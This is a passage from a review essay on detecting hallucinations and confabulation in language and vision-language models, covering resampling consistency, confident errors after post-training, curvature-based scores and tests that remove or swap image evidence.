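
By this definition, repeated errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending on the model and dataset. The figures also depend heavily on how agreement between answers is measured. Darshan and colleagues first compared the words in the answers. When they instead required the answers to entail each other, the range fell to between 7% and 56%. The category also includes some refusals, such as when Llama 3.1 8B responded three times that it could not determine which cathedral a question meant.

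Disagreement among the three answers detected flickering errors well, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but did poorly on ghosts, at 0.34 to 0.55. The overall AUROC is the average of these two figures, weighted by how common each kind of error is. If $\pi$ is the share of errors that are ghosts,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \pi\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{ghost}} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{flickering}}.$$

For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, this gives $0.665 \times 0.546 + 0.335 \times 0.927 \approx 0.67$. The detector is very good on a third of the errors and close to guessing on the rest, but someone who saw only the 0.67 might conclude that it is mediocre on all of them.

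| TriviaQA | Share of errors repeated | AUROC on repeated errors | AUROC on varying errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 77.4% | 0.506 | 0.963 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.9% | 0.515 | 0.948 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.5% | 0.546 | 0.927 | 0.67 |
| Dream 7B | 30.3% | 0.511 | 0.881 | 0.77 |

The average can even reverse a comparison between models. The detector is better at catching varying errors in LLaDA than in Dream, and about equally poor at catching repeated ones. But its overall AUROC is much higher on Dream, because Dream repeats its errors less often. A consistency test may therefore score higher on one model because of the kinds of errors that model makes, not because the test is better at detecting them.

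### Checking for circularity

Darshan and colleagues point out that the gap between the two kinds of error is partly circular, since agreement among the answers both defines the groups and produces the score. The two measures had correlations of −0.94 to −1.00. The researchers therefore kept the groups fixed and scored the errors in other ways.

They first measured how much the full responses differed in wording and in meaning. The gap shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.13–0.29 for wording and 0.08–0.26 for meaning. This only partly solves the problem, because both scores still came from the same three responses, and two responses that name the same sport will share some words and some meaning.

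For LLaDA, the researchers also drew 18 answers to each of 50 questions per dataset, using nine to sort the errors and the other nine to score them. The gap in meaning was 0.288 on TriviaQA, 0.078 on HotpotQA and 0.019 on PopQA. This check shows that the repetition isn't just luck in a small sample, but it is not fully independent, because a model that repeats an answer in one batch will usually repeat it in the next.

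The best check uses no repeated answers. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, which start with a fully masked response and fill in the words over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on a single run's record of when the model settled on each word and how confident it was. For LLaDA, the detector's AUROC was about 0.1 lower on repeated errors than on varying ones in all three datasets. Dream showed the same pattern, but only the gap on PopQA was statistically significant. Across the two models, the detector still scored between 0.60 and 0.79 on repeated errors, above the 0.5 expected by chance.

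Whether an error repeats depends on the model as well as the question. There were 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream failed. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated a wrong answer while Dream's wrong answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. Both models repeated a wrong answer on 67. When asked for Dickens's unfinished last novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* every time, while Dream named *Bleak House* once and gave two other wrong titles. The correct answer is *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*. It's hard to see how LLaDA could have good evidence for *Bleak House*, which Dickens finished 17 years before his death. The answer looks more like a default guess than a misconception.

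### Getting known answers wrong

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though it has learned the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) first tested what three models knew. They asked each question once at a temperature of zero and five times at 0.5, after showing the model three worked examples. They counted the answer as known if all six attempts were right and as unknown if none were. Only 3% to 5% of questions had mixed results, so resampling at 0.5 rarely turned a wrong answer into the right one.

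They then put the known questions into different prompts. Some asked for accuracy, some adopted a persona, and some resembled ordinary requests for help. The models got 4% to 14% of the known questions wrong. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

To check whether the model contained the right answers, the researchers steered it at 48 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. The steering direction was the average hidden state for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. Steering doesn't add facts, so it should help only when the model already has the answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones.

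The difference supports the researchers' distinction, but it may have a simpler explanation. They selected known questions on which a change of prompt had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Another disturbance, in any direction, might change some of these answers back to the right one. A random-direction control would test this. About four in five of the errors on known questions also remained after steering, although the researchers had designed it to favour the truth.

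Simhi and colleagues found these errors by rewording prompts, so the errors are fragile under rewording. They may still be stable when the same prompt is resampled. The researchers measured the models' certainty with semantic entropy, the probability of the first token, and the difference in probability between that token and the next most likely one. For the threshold, they chose the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the model and measure, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were above this certainty threshold. Any imperfect measure will leave some errors on the wrong side of a threshold, so the number of confident errors is more striking than their existence.

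The confident errors also tended to recur across prompts. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, the confident errors from two prompt settings overlapped by 41% on average, compared with 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The researchers take this as evidence that confident errors are more than noise. That seems right, but the overlap doesn't necessarily show that these errors have a special cause. If a model's certainty about a question carries over from one prompt to another, the questions it is most certain about under each prompt will overlap more than questions picked at random.

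The stability of these errors is harder to defend as a sign of evidence when the model has learned the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answers "Arctic fox" even though it has learned that the right answer is the polar bear. It could also have some evidence for the fox, but a model that followed the balance of its evidence would answer "polar bear" to both prompts.

### Post-training and confident errors

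*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, reported that confident errors were more common in instruction-tuned models. In one setting, about a fifth of Mistral-7B's errors on known questions had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured this effect in five pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its post-trained assistant version. They asked 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA at a temperature of zero. They called a wrong answer a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

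| | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Share of confident answers that were wrong, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common. Part of the increase reflects greater confidence in general, since confident correct answers also became more common. But the share of confident answers that were wrong rose too, so high confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct.

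The exact multiples are uncertain. In another comparison on the same questions, Qwen3-8B's confident errors rose from 92 to 924, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. Some of the rise comes from the chat format that post-trained models normally use. Without it, three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. That comparison isn't perfectly matched either, because the base models' prompts included two worked examples and the post-trained models' prompts included none.

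Huang and colleagues also followed one model, Tülu 3, through its post-training. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, and to 621 after preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. It reached 852 after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

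This sequence is important evidence on whether stability comes from grounding, because post-training probably taught the model little about the obscure people and works in PopQA's questions. If the model's evidence about them stayed much the same while confident errors became 13.5 times as common, most of the added confidence must have come from something other than evidence. Consistent with this, Cox and colleagues found that resampling detected errors better in the base version of Llama 2 7B than in the chat version.

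One proposed cause is the loss function used in preference optimisation, which rewards widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses even when it is already large. Huang and colleagues capped this gap, with a lower cap when the original model was uncertain. After eight passes through the training data, Mistral-7B made 35% fewer confident errors with the cap than without it. After a single pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. The cap seems to help mainly against overtraining, and the loss function doesn't explain why confident errors had already become common after supervised fine-tuning.

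### Raising the temperature

Huang and colleagues then tested whether stronger resampling could change these errors. They took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Mistral-7B, same wrong answer | Mistral-7B, right answer | Qwen3-8B, same wrong answer | Qwen3-8B, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
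| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

At a temperature of 1, more than half of the wrong answers changed under resampling, mostly to other wrong answers. But the higher temperature hardly made agreement among samples better at separating confident errors from confident correct answers. For Mistral-7B, the AUROC rose only from 0.512 at a temperature of 0.2 to 0.548 at a temperature of 1. The correct answers must have scattered almost as much as the wrong ones.

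The researchers also report that semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on post-trained ones. The 0.51 probably applies only to confident answers, because Farquhar and colleagues included chat models and still found an average of 0.79 across all errors.

Other signals did better on confident answers. The entropy of the next-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 on Mistral-7B and 0.73 on Qwen3-8B. Even when a model gives one token a probability above 0.95, the remaining probability tends to be more spread out when the answer is wrong. Probes on the middle and later layers of several Mistral-7B versions reached AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.82.

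In some of the confident errors, the model partly knew the right answer. On TriviaQA, the first token of the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among all possible tokens. On PopQA, it typically ranked 42nd for Mistral-7B and 16th for Qwen3-8B. The TriviaQA cases resemble the known answers in *HACK*, while many of the PopQA cases look like guesses made without relevant knowledge.

### Flat and sharp minima

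A possible reply is that resampling is the wrong disturbance, and that stable errors are fragile in a way the model's answers don't show. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* develops this idea using the loss, which is higher when the model assigns an answer a lower probability. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. A setting of the weights where the loss is low is a flat minimum if the loss rises slowly in every direction away from it, and a sharp minimum if the loss rises steeply in some direction.

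The hypothesis is that a model learns facts from many different contexts, so several features support each fact and the loss minimum is flat. Errors that persist under resampling come from memorising sparse or noisy patterns and sit in sharp minima. The model gives both kinds of answer confidently, but a small change to the weights should disturb the errors more than the facts.

For a single weight $w$, suppose the loss near the minimum is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The slope is then $\lambda w$, so moving the weight 0.1 from the minimum gives a slope of 0.1 if $\lambda = 1$ and 0.25 if $\lambda = 2.5$. With many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature in any direction. The researchers calculated $\lambda_{\max}$ on Llama-3-8B for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors from TriviaQA, all with a probability above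 80%. The average was 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts.

Calculating $\lambda_{\max}$ is slow, so the detector estimates sharpness in another way. It takes the model's own answer, picks out the key name or term, and calculates the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. It then adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and calculates a second gradient, $\tilde g$, for the same answer. The score is

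$$S = \lVert g \rVert\,\big(1 - \cos(g, \tilde g)\big).$$

A high score, which the method treats as a sign of error, requires a large original gradient and a large change in its direction.

To test the gradient score on errors that persist under resampling, the researchers drew five answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and kept only questions with consistent answers. The score's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78 on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. It was well ahead of every alternative on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where it reached 0.782 on Llama-3-8B and the next best method reached 0.664. Its lead was much smaller elsewhere. On Natural Questions with the same model, it reached 0.766 and a version of semantic entropy reached 0.761. Semantic entropy should have been close to 0.5 if the answers in this subset were all fully consistent, so the filter must have let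 through some variation. These errors are therefore less consistent under resampling than the ones Tan and colleagues studied.

### Curvature or confidence

The researchers justify their score with a theorem about the size of the disturbed gradient:

$$\lVert \tilde g \rVert \lesssim \lambda_{\max}\,\lVert \nu \rVert,$$

where $\nu$ is the change in the weights that would have the same effect as the noise. This is only an upper bound. A sharp minimum allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A push of size 1 in the second direction produces a gradient of only 0.1, although $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10.

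The theorem also assumes that the model is exactly at a minimum, where the undisturbed gradient $g$ is zero. The length of $g$ is a factor in the score, so every answer would score zero if this assumption held, and the detector works only because real models aren't exactly at a minimum.

The undisturbed gradient may account for much of the gap between facts and stubborn errors. For a model choosing between two answers, let $w$ be the lead of the chosen answer over the other, so that its probability is $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The loss is $-\ln p$, its slope has size $1-p$, and its curvature is $p(1-p)$. All three shrink as the model becomes more certain. At $p = 0.98$ the curvature is 0.0196, and at $p = 0.95$ it is 0.0475, or 2.4 times as large. A small difference in confidence could therefore produce a similar gap. The researchers required a probability above 80% in both groups but do not report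 matching the groups more closely. They also do not test $\lVert g \rVert$ on its own, which would show how much the noise adds.

The size of the noise is another reason for doubt. At the default setting, it was 8 to 47 times as large as the embeddings, depending on the model. That is far too large for an argument about small changes near a minimum, and it probably leaves little of the question in the prompt intact. The researchers conclude that sharpness must be a large-scale feature of the loss. Another explanation is that the exact disturbance matters little because $\lVert g \rVert$ largely determines the ranking. On Llama-3-8B, adding only a blank space to the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.815 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.813 for the noise.

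The results also depend on the noise level more than the paper suggests. On Llama-2-7B, AUROC ranged from 0.692 to 0.798 on SQuAD and from 0.695 to 0.779 on Natural Questions as the noise level varied from 0.001 to 1. The paper reports that performance varies by less than 2% over this range, which is true of TriviaQA but not of these two datasets. The default level of 0.1 gave the lowest score on both, and there is no obvious reason for a measure of curvature to do worst at an intermediate noise level.

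The results also depend on how the researchers identified errors. In their main tests, which covered all kinds of error, they compared each answer with the answer key by similarity of meaning, and the gradient score beat the alternatives in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they compared answers by overlapping words instead, it was best in only six. One of their examples of an error that persists under resampling is "GED" (an American high school equivalency certificate), given for a question about the certificate people often earn after high school. The answer key gives "elementary school education certificate", which seems no better.

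The results on TruthfulQA are hard to reconcile with the proposed explanation. The gradient score reached 0.66 to 0.70, while semantic entropy reached only 0.42 to 0.55. Many of this dataset's misconceptions would have appeared in varied contexts in the training data. If repeated support from varied sources produces flat minima, the minima for these misconceptions should be as flat as those for facts, and the score should not detect them. The score may instead be detecting slightly lower confidence in false answers, which would be useful but would not show that those answers lack support.

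## Taking the evidence away

Resampling, rewording and slight noise all leave the evidence in place. If a tester removes the evidence instead and the answer stays the same, the answer looks less grounded.

### Questions about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models without attaching any pictures. The questions covered 20 subjects, including chest X-rays, birds and handwritten notes. Frontier models of late 2025, such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered as if they had a picture more than 60% of the time on average. When a prompt told the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, the rate was 90% to 100% for most of them.

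The invented details were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas licence plate number as "BYR 3342" and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. These are unusually clear cases of confabulation because no picture existed to support the answers. We can recognise them without an answer key or a test of whether the answers are stable.

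The 60% figure measures how often the models failed to notice that the picture was missing. GPT-5 judged whether each response mentioned the missing picture or expressed uncertainty, and any response that did neither counted as a mirage. The models noticed more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces, but this advantage disappeared when a line was added stating that the message had one attachment.

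Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef (2025), in *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task*, found that Llama 3.2 Vision also tended to imagine content when given black images, which contain no visual information. After fine-tuning, its explanations resembled human ones about as closely with limited vision as with the full picture, so a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a model used the picture.

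### The same diagnosis under two tests

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis after telling it that one medical image was attached, when none was. They used 200 random seeds for each of five types of image: skin moles, heart tracings, brain scans, chest X-rays and pathology slides. The diagnoses varied with the seed. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered both. Some of the diseases were emergencies, such as a severe type of heart attack.

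A diagnosis of melanoma from this experiment is fragile under resampling, because another seed may produce a different disease or none. But the model's tendency to diagnose persists when the evidence is removed, because it still names diseases with no image. Both the change in diagnosis across seeds and the failure to stop diagnosing without an image are signs of confabulation.

The variation between seeds also complicates the removal test. Suppose a model ignores pictures of moles and answers "melanoma" 40% of the time and "harmless" 60% of the time. Two runs will agree with probability $0.4^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.52$, so the answer will differ between one run with the picture and one without it 48% of the time, even though the picture has no effect. A tester who compared single answers could mistake this for grounding. Sampling many answers in each condition and comparing how often each diagnosis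 occurs avoids this mistake. Asadi and colleagues also suggest this comparison, on the grounds that a model isn't using the picture if its answers have the same distribution with and without it.

### How much accuracy survives

Removing the pictures from a benchmark shows how many of its questions a model can get right without them. Asadi and colleagues divided each model's accuracy without pictures by its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, four frontier models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones near the top.

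Some of the accuracy a model keeps when the evidence is removed is luck. *ModaLens* (2026) reports an accuracy of 73.1% on 52 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, and 53.8% with the question alone. The model kept 74% of its accuracy without the image, but guessing would score 50% on these questions, which is 68% of the original accuracy, so the question text helped very little.

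The average also hides differences between models. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark of 1,042 questions, GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly without the images, or 71% of its normal accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro answered only 335 correctly, or 47% of its normal accuracy. Its accuracy was 32% without the images and rose by 37 percentage points with them. This conflicts with the researchers' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain in every case they tested.

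The researchers fine-tuned a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out test set, it outscored every frontier model and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain these scores, so the questions and answer options must contain patterns that point to the right answer, which the model learned in training. Its answers had some support, but that support came from how the benchmark was written and had nothing to do with the patient.

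Researchers removed the images from three benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1 with and without a sentence saying that the image had been removed and that the model should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower with the sentence on all three. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse with the sentence in 23 subjects and better in five.

Asadi and colleagues think that a model answering as if it can see the missing picture draws on hidden cues that it doesn't use when told the picture is missing and asked to guess. That is possible, but the added sentence also told the model to rely on its knowledge and to write out a reason, and either instruction could lower the score. A prompt that mentions the missing picture without asking for a guess would help separate these explanations. Benchmark builders often ask a model to guess when they want to find questions that don't need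 the picture. Whatever causes the lower score, this check will miss some of those questions.

### Labelling single answers

A benchmark ratio doesn't show which of a model's answers depended on the picture. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tried to label individual answers by running open models on each question with and without its picture. They sorted the responses given with the picture as follows:

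- **Mirage-like:** the model gives the same answer without the picture, in similar words (a cosine similarity above 0.7 between the words used).
- **Non-mirage-like:** without the picture, the model expresses uncertainty or replies that it can't answer.
- **Ambiguous:** without the picture, the model answers confidently but differently. The researchers left these cases out.

GPT-4o-mini then reworded each question four times without changing its meaning. For some questions, one wording produced a mirage-like response and another did not, although the picture was the same. So an irrelevant perturbation can change the result of an evidence perturbation. For example, a model might answer "Is there evidence of pneumonia?" without an X-ray but ask for the X-ray when the question is "Does this image show pneumonia?" A single removal test that uses only one wording is therefore not a reliable way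 to label an answer.

The researchers used these flips to build matched pairs of responses, one of each kind, to nearly the same question about the same picture. They trained probes on the pairs and tested the probes on a balanced set, where guessing scores 50%.

| Accuracy | Word-based classifier | Probe on the response with the picture | Probe on the difference between the two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
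| Ovis2.5-2B, VQA-RAD | 61.9% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Ovis2.5-2B, three benchmarks | 64.9% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, VQA-RAD | 59.1% | 72.0% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, three benchmarks | 52.2% | 61.2% | 77.4% |

The figures in the last column are high, but they don't carry over to a monitor that has only the normal response. That probe reads

$$\Delta h = h^{\text{img}} - h^{\varnothing},$$

the hidden states with the picture minus those without it, so it needs a second run. It is also close to circular, because the researchers had made the labels by comparing the same two runs. If the model responds without the picture by explaining that it can't see one, its hidden states will probably be very different from those of a normal answer, and the probe may simply detect the refusal. Anyone with both responses could read the refusal directly. The middle column is the fairer test of whether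 a single response contains a sign of its own grounding. It contains some, since the probes beat the word-based classifier by 7 to 13 points, but far from enough to rely on.

### Text bias or an invented image

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose that mirages come in two forms. In a *textual bias*, the model infers the answer from the question and ignores the picture. In a *spurious image*, it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. Removing giveaway wording from the training data might fix textual biases but not spurious images.

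Their evidence is indirect. Probes worked best on VQA-RAD, where the text usually gives little away. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the mirage-producing questions in VQA-RAD needed the picture, compared with 58% in MMMU-Pro and 50% in MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark. The researchers also measured how much the question $Q$ raised the model's probability for the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\varnothing$:

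$$\mathrm{PHI} = \log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\varnothing).$$

For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which corresponds to the question making the right answer about 3.3 times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely.

If the two forms used different internal mechanisms, training a probe on only one kind of question should make it more accurate. The researchers trained probes separately on questions that needed a picture and questions that didn't, and accuracy stayed between 58% and 61%. They call the two-way split a hypothesis, and it has little support. VQA-RAD also has more yes-or-no questions than the other benchmarks, which could affect the probes for unrelated reasons.

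### Removing the picture one word at a time

Shen, Wu and Rajan (2026), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-Negative Tokens*, measured the picture's influence on each token of a caption. They replaced the picture $v$ with a version $v^*$ buried in noise, kept all the words already written, and compared the probabilities of the next token $y_t$:

$$d(y_t) = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v) - p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v^*)}{\max\big[p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v),\ p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, v^*)\big]}$$

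If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, then $d = 0.75$ and the token depends on the picture. If it falls from 0.90 to 0.85, then $d \approx 0.06$. The researchers counted a token as unaffected if $d$ was between −0.25 and 0.25.

When a fine-tuned LLaVA 1.5 captioned 500 photos, most of the objects it invented were named by tokens unaffected by removing the picture, as the removal test should find. But most of the real objects were too, so flagging every object named by an unaffected token would also flag most of the real ones.

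The method tends to underestimate grounding because it removes the picture but keeps the caption's earlier words. In a caption that mentioned a "Nintendo Wii console", the "N" and "console" depended on the picture, while the tokens between them did not. Those tokens are no less grounded than the "N", because the picture led the model to write "N" and the text was then enough to finish the name. Similarly, if a caption begins with a man throwing something in a park, "frisbee" may be likely even without the picture.

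The researchers attribute most inventions to language habits, partly because about 95% of invented objects were within three tokens of an unaffected token. However, most tokens in a caption are unaffected, so nearly any word would be close to one. To show that invented objects differ from real ones, the researchers would need to count how often real objects are equally close.

A high score doesn't show that a claim is true, either. When a model mistakes a microwave for a television, its wrong answer still depends on the picture. Training a model to depend more on pictures also doesn't reliably make its descriptions more accurate. When Shen and colleagues gave more weight in training to tokens that depended on the picture, the share of LLaVA 1.5 7B's captions with an invented object rose from 54.2% to 56.8% with one training set and fell from 57.0% to 52.2% with another.

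### Concepts in pure noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) looked for a possible source of this content inside models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. They trained these on the hidden states that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, produced for 1.3 million images of random noise, then looked for the real photos that activated each feature most strongly.

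Many of the features corresponded to a recognisable theme, although the autoencoders were never trained on real photos. Some could also change the model's output. Adding one of these features to CLIP's hidden states changed the top label to the matching theme for all 32 unrelated test photos. CLIP's hidden states therefore have meaningful structure even when the input has none. A feature can be slightly active without deciding the output, so this doesn't mean that CLIP labels noise as a dog.

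Shuffling small patches of photos unexpectedly activated up to 38 more features on average in CLIP, and shuffling the words of a text activated up to 81 more in the language model Pythia. Suresh and colleagues conclude that models use more concepts as the input loses its structure. But they had trained the autoencoders that identify these features on ordinary photos and text, and an autoencoder may simply need more features to describe an unfamiliar hidden state.

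The link to hallucinated text comes from a third experiment, in which Gemma 2B summarised 1,006 articles. Features active while the model read an article predicted with 73% accuracy whether its summary would be more or less faithful than the median. For the least faithful quarter of summaries, switching off ten of these features lowered the average hallucination score from 0.91 to 0.72. Some of that drop may be regression to the mean, since summaries chosen for their bad scores tend to improve after any change that makes the model write new ones.

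### Cutting the link to the question

When a model answers from memory, the closest equivalent to removing the evidence is blocking the flow of information from the question. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* did this and found that a truthfulness probe's prediction changed for only some answers. Those answers were more accurate and tended to involve better-known people and things. For the others, the prediction hardly changed even when the model was given only its own answer, without the question.

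This fits the logic of removal, since the verdicts that stayed the same when the question was blocked belonged to less reliable answers. But the result may be an artefact. Blocking the question may mostly remove signs of truth, which would move verdicts from "true" to "false". Only answers that the probe first judged true could then change verdict, and these are more often correct anyway. Comparing answers with the same original verdict would avoid this problem. The experiment also measures only what a probe can read from the model, and the model might give the same answer in either case.

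### When the picture and prior knowledge agree

A deeper problem with the removal test is that an answer can be grounded in the evidence and still stay the same when the evidence is removed. Suppose a model sees a photo of a red strawberry and is asked what colour it is. It answers "red", and it gives the same answer without the photo, because strawberries are usually red. The test counts this as a sign that the first answer wasn't grounded in the photo. But the model may have based that answer on the photo and relied on its general knowledge only when the photo was gone.

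The photo and the model's prior knowledge are each enough to produce the answer, so the model can still give it when the photo is removed. To separate their effects, a tester needs a photo that supports a different answer, such as one of a blue strawberry.

| What would produce "red" | No photo | Photo of a blue strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| Only the photo | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Only prior knowledge | Still "red" | Still "red" |
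| Either one, with the photo taking priority | Still "red" | Answer changes |

Removal can't distinguish the last two rows, but a conflicting photo can. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses 469 such pictures, including a blue strawberry and an orange elephant. It analyses the cases where a model names the colour in the picture when asked about "this" object and the normal colour when asked what it "usually" is. In these cases, the model has access to both sources, and the wording of the question determines which it uses.

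When a model answers wrongly about a conflicting picture, the reason is unclear. If it answers "red" to the blue strawberry, it may have ignored the photo, or it may have registered the blue but answered from prior knowledge. The same ambiguity arises when a model answers "parrot" to the pirate with an eagle on his shoulder.

Overdetermination could affect much of the benchmark results. Asadi and colleagues removed every MicroVQA question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without images, which left 240 of the 1,042. GPT-5.1's accuracy with images was 61.5% on the full set and 15.4% on the remaining questions. By our calculation, about 94% of its correct answers were therefore on questions that at least one of the three models could also get right without the image. GPT-5.1 may still have used the images on those questions, but we can't determine this from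 its benchmark scores.

### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight open systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For 1,852 questions about whether a particular finding was present, they also swapped in X-rays from other patients. One swap used an X-ray with the same label for the finding, and the other used one with the opposite label, which changed the correct answer.

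The same-label swap is an important control because a model might change its answers whenever the picture changes, without recognising the finding in either picture. The researchers therefore subtracted the share of correct answers that changed under the same-label swap from the share that changed under the opposite-label swap. The result is zero for a system that always gives the same answer and for one that changes its answers without regard to the label.

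| Share of correct answers that changed | Same label | Opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

(The differences use only the cases with both swaps, so they don't always match the other columns exactly.)

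LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, so the X-rays had no effect on its answers. It was right on 60% of these questions because 60% of the findings were present. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it reversed. The first three models used the X-rays, but they kept roughly half of their correct answers when the evidence supported the opposite answer.

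Those answers may not all have come from prior knowledge. The image-only classifier reads no question text and computes every answer from the X-ray, but it also kept 40% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap, because it fails to recognise many findings. A model can keep an answer because it ignored the new picture or because it misread it, and the swap alone doesn't show which. How often answers changed also varied widely by finding. The four systems that used the X-rays changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of them changed only 2% to 6% of those about atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung).

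Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced the X-rays with random noise or a photo of a cat. The first three models in the table then answered "no" whenever they answered at all. (Gemma often refused, on the grounds that the picture showed no chest.) So every correct "no" stayed the same unless the model refused, and every correct "yes" changed. More likely than not using the X-ray to rule out disease, the models default to "no" when the picture shows nothing relevant, and many of the unchanged answers had used the X-ray. Removal can therefore be misleading, because the same results could be read as showing that the models use X-rays only to find disease.

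Qwen3-VL-32B kept 64% of its correct answers when the X-ray was removed and 52% when it was swapped for one with the opposite label. At least 12% of its correct answers must therefore have stayed the same without an X-ray but changed with an opposite-label one, as overdetermined answers would. Some of these might have changed with any new X-ray, since a quarter of the correct answers changed when the new X-ray had the same label.

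The researchers then blacked out the part of the X-ray where radiologists had marked the finding. This changed 18% to 34% of the correct answers from the three models that used the image, compared with 3% to 10% when they blacked out an equal area in a corner. The models were no more confident about answers that depended on the marked region than about the rest. High confidence makes an answer stable under resampling, so this result is a reason not to treat stability as a sign that a model used the relevant evidence.

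### Erasing only the finding

Current commercial models do much better when the image is blank. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. When the researchers replaced 183 medical images with plain grey ones, no model reported the finding, and all nine asked for a better image. The instructions had offered that option, which may partly explain why these models did better than those of 2025.

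The researchers also erased only the lesion, such as a polyp or a tumour, and filled the gap with realistic tissue. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact. The models correctly reported the lesion in 83% to 89% of the pictures that contained it. When the lesion had been erased, they still reported it in 41% (Gemini 4 Argon) to 62% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 219 pictures.

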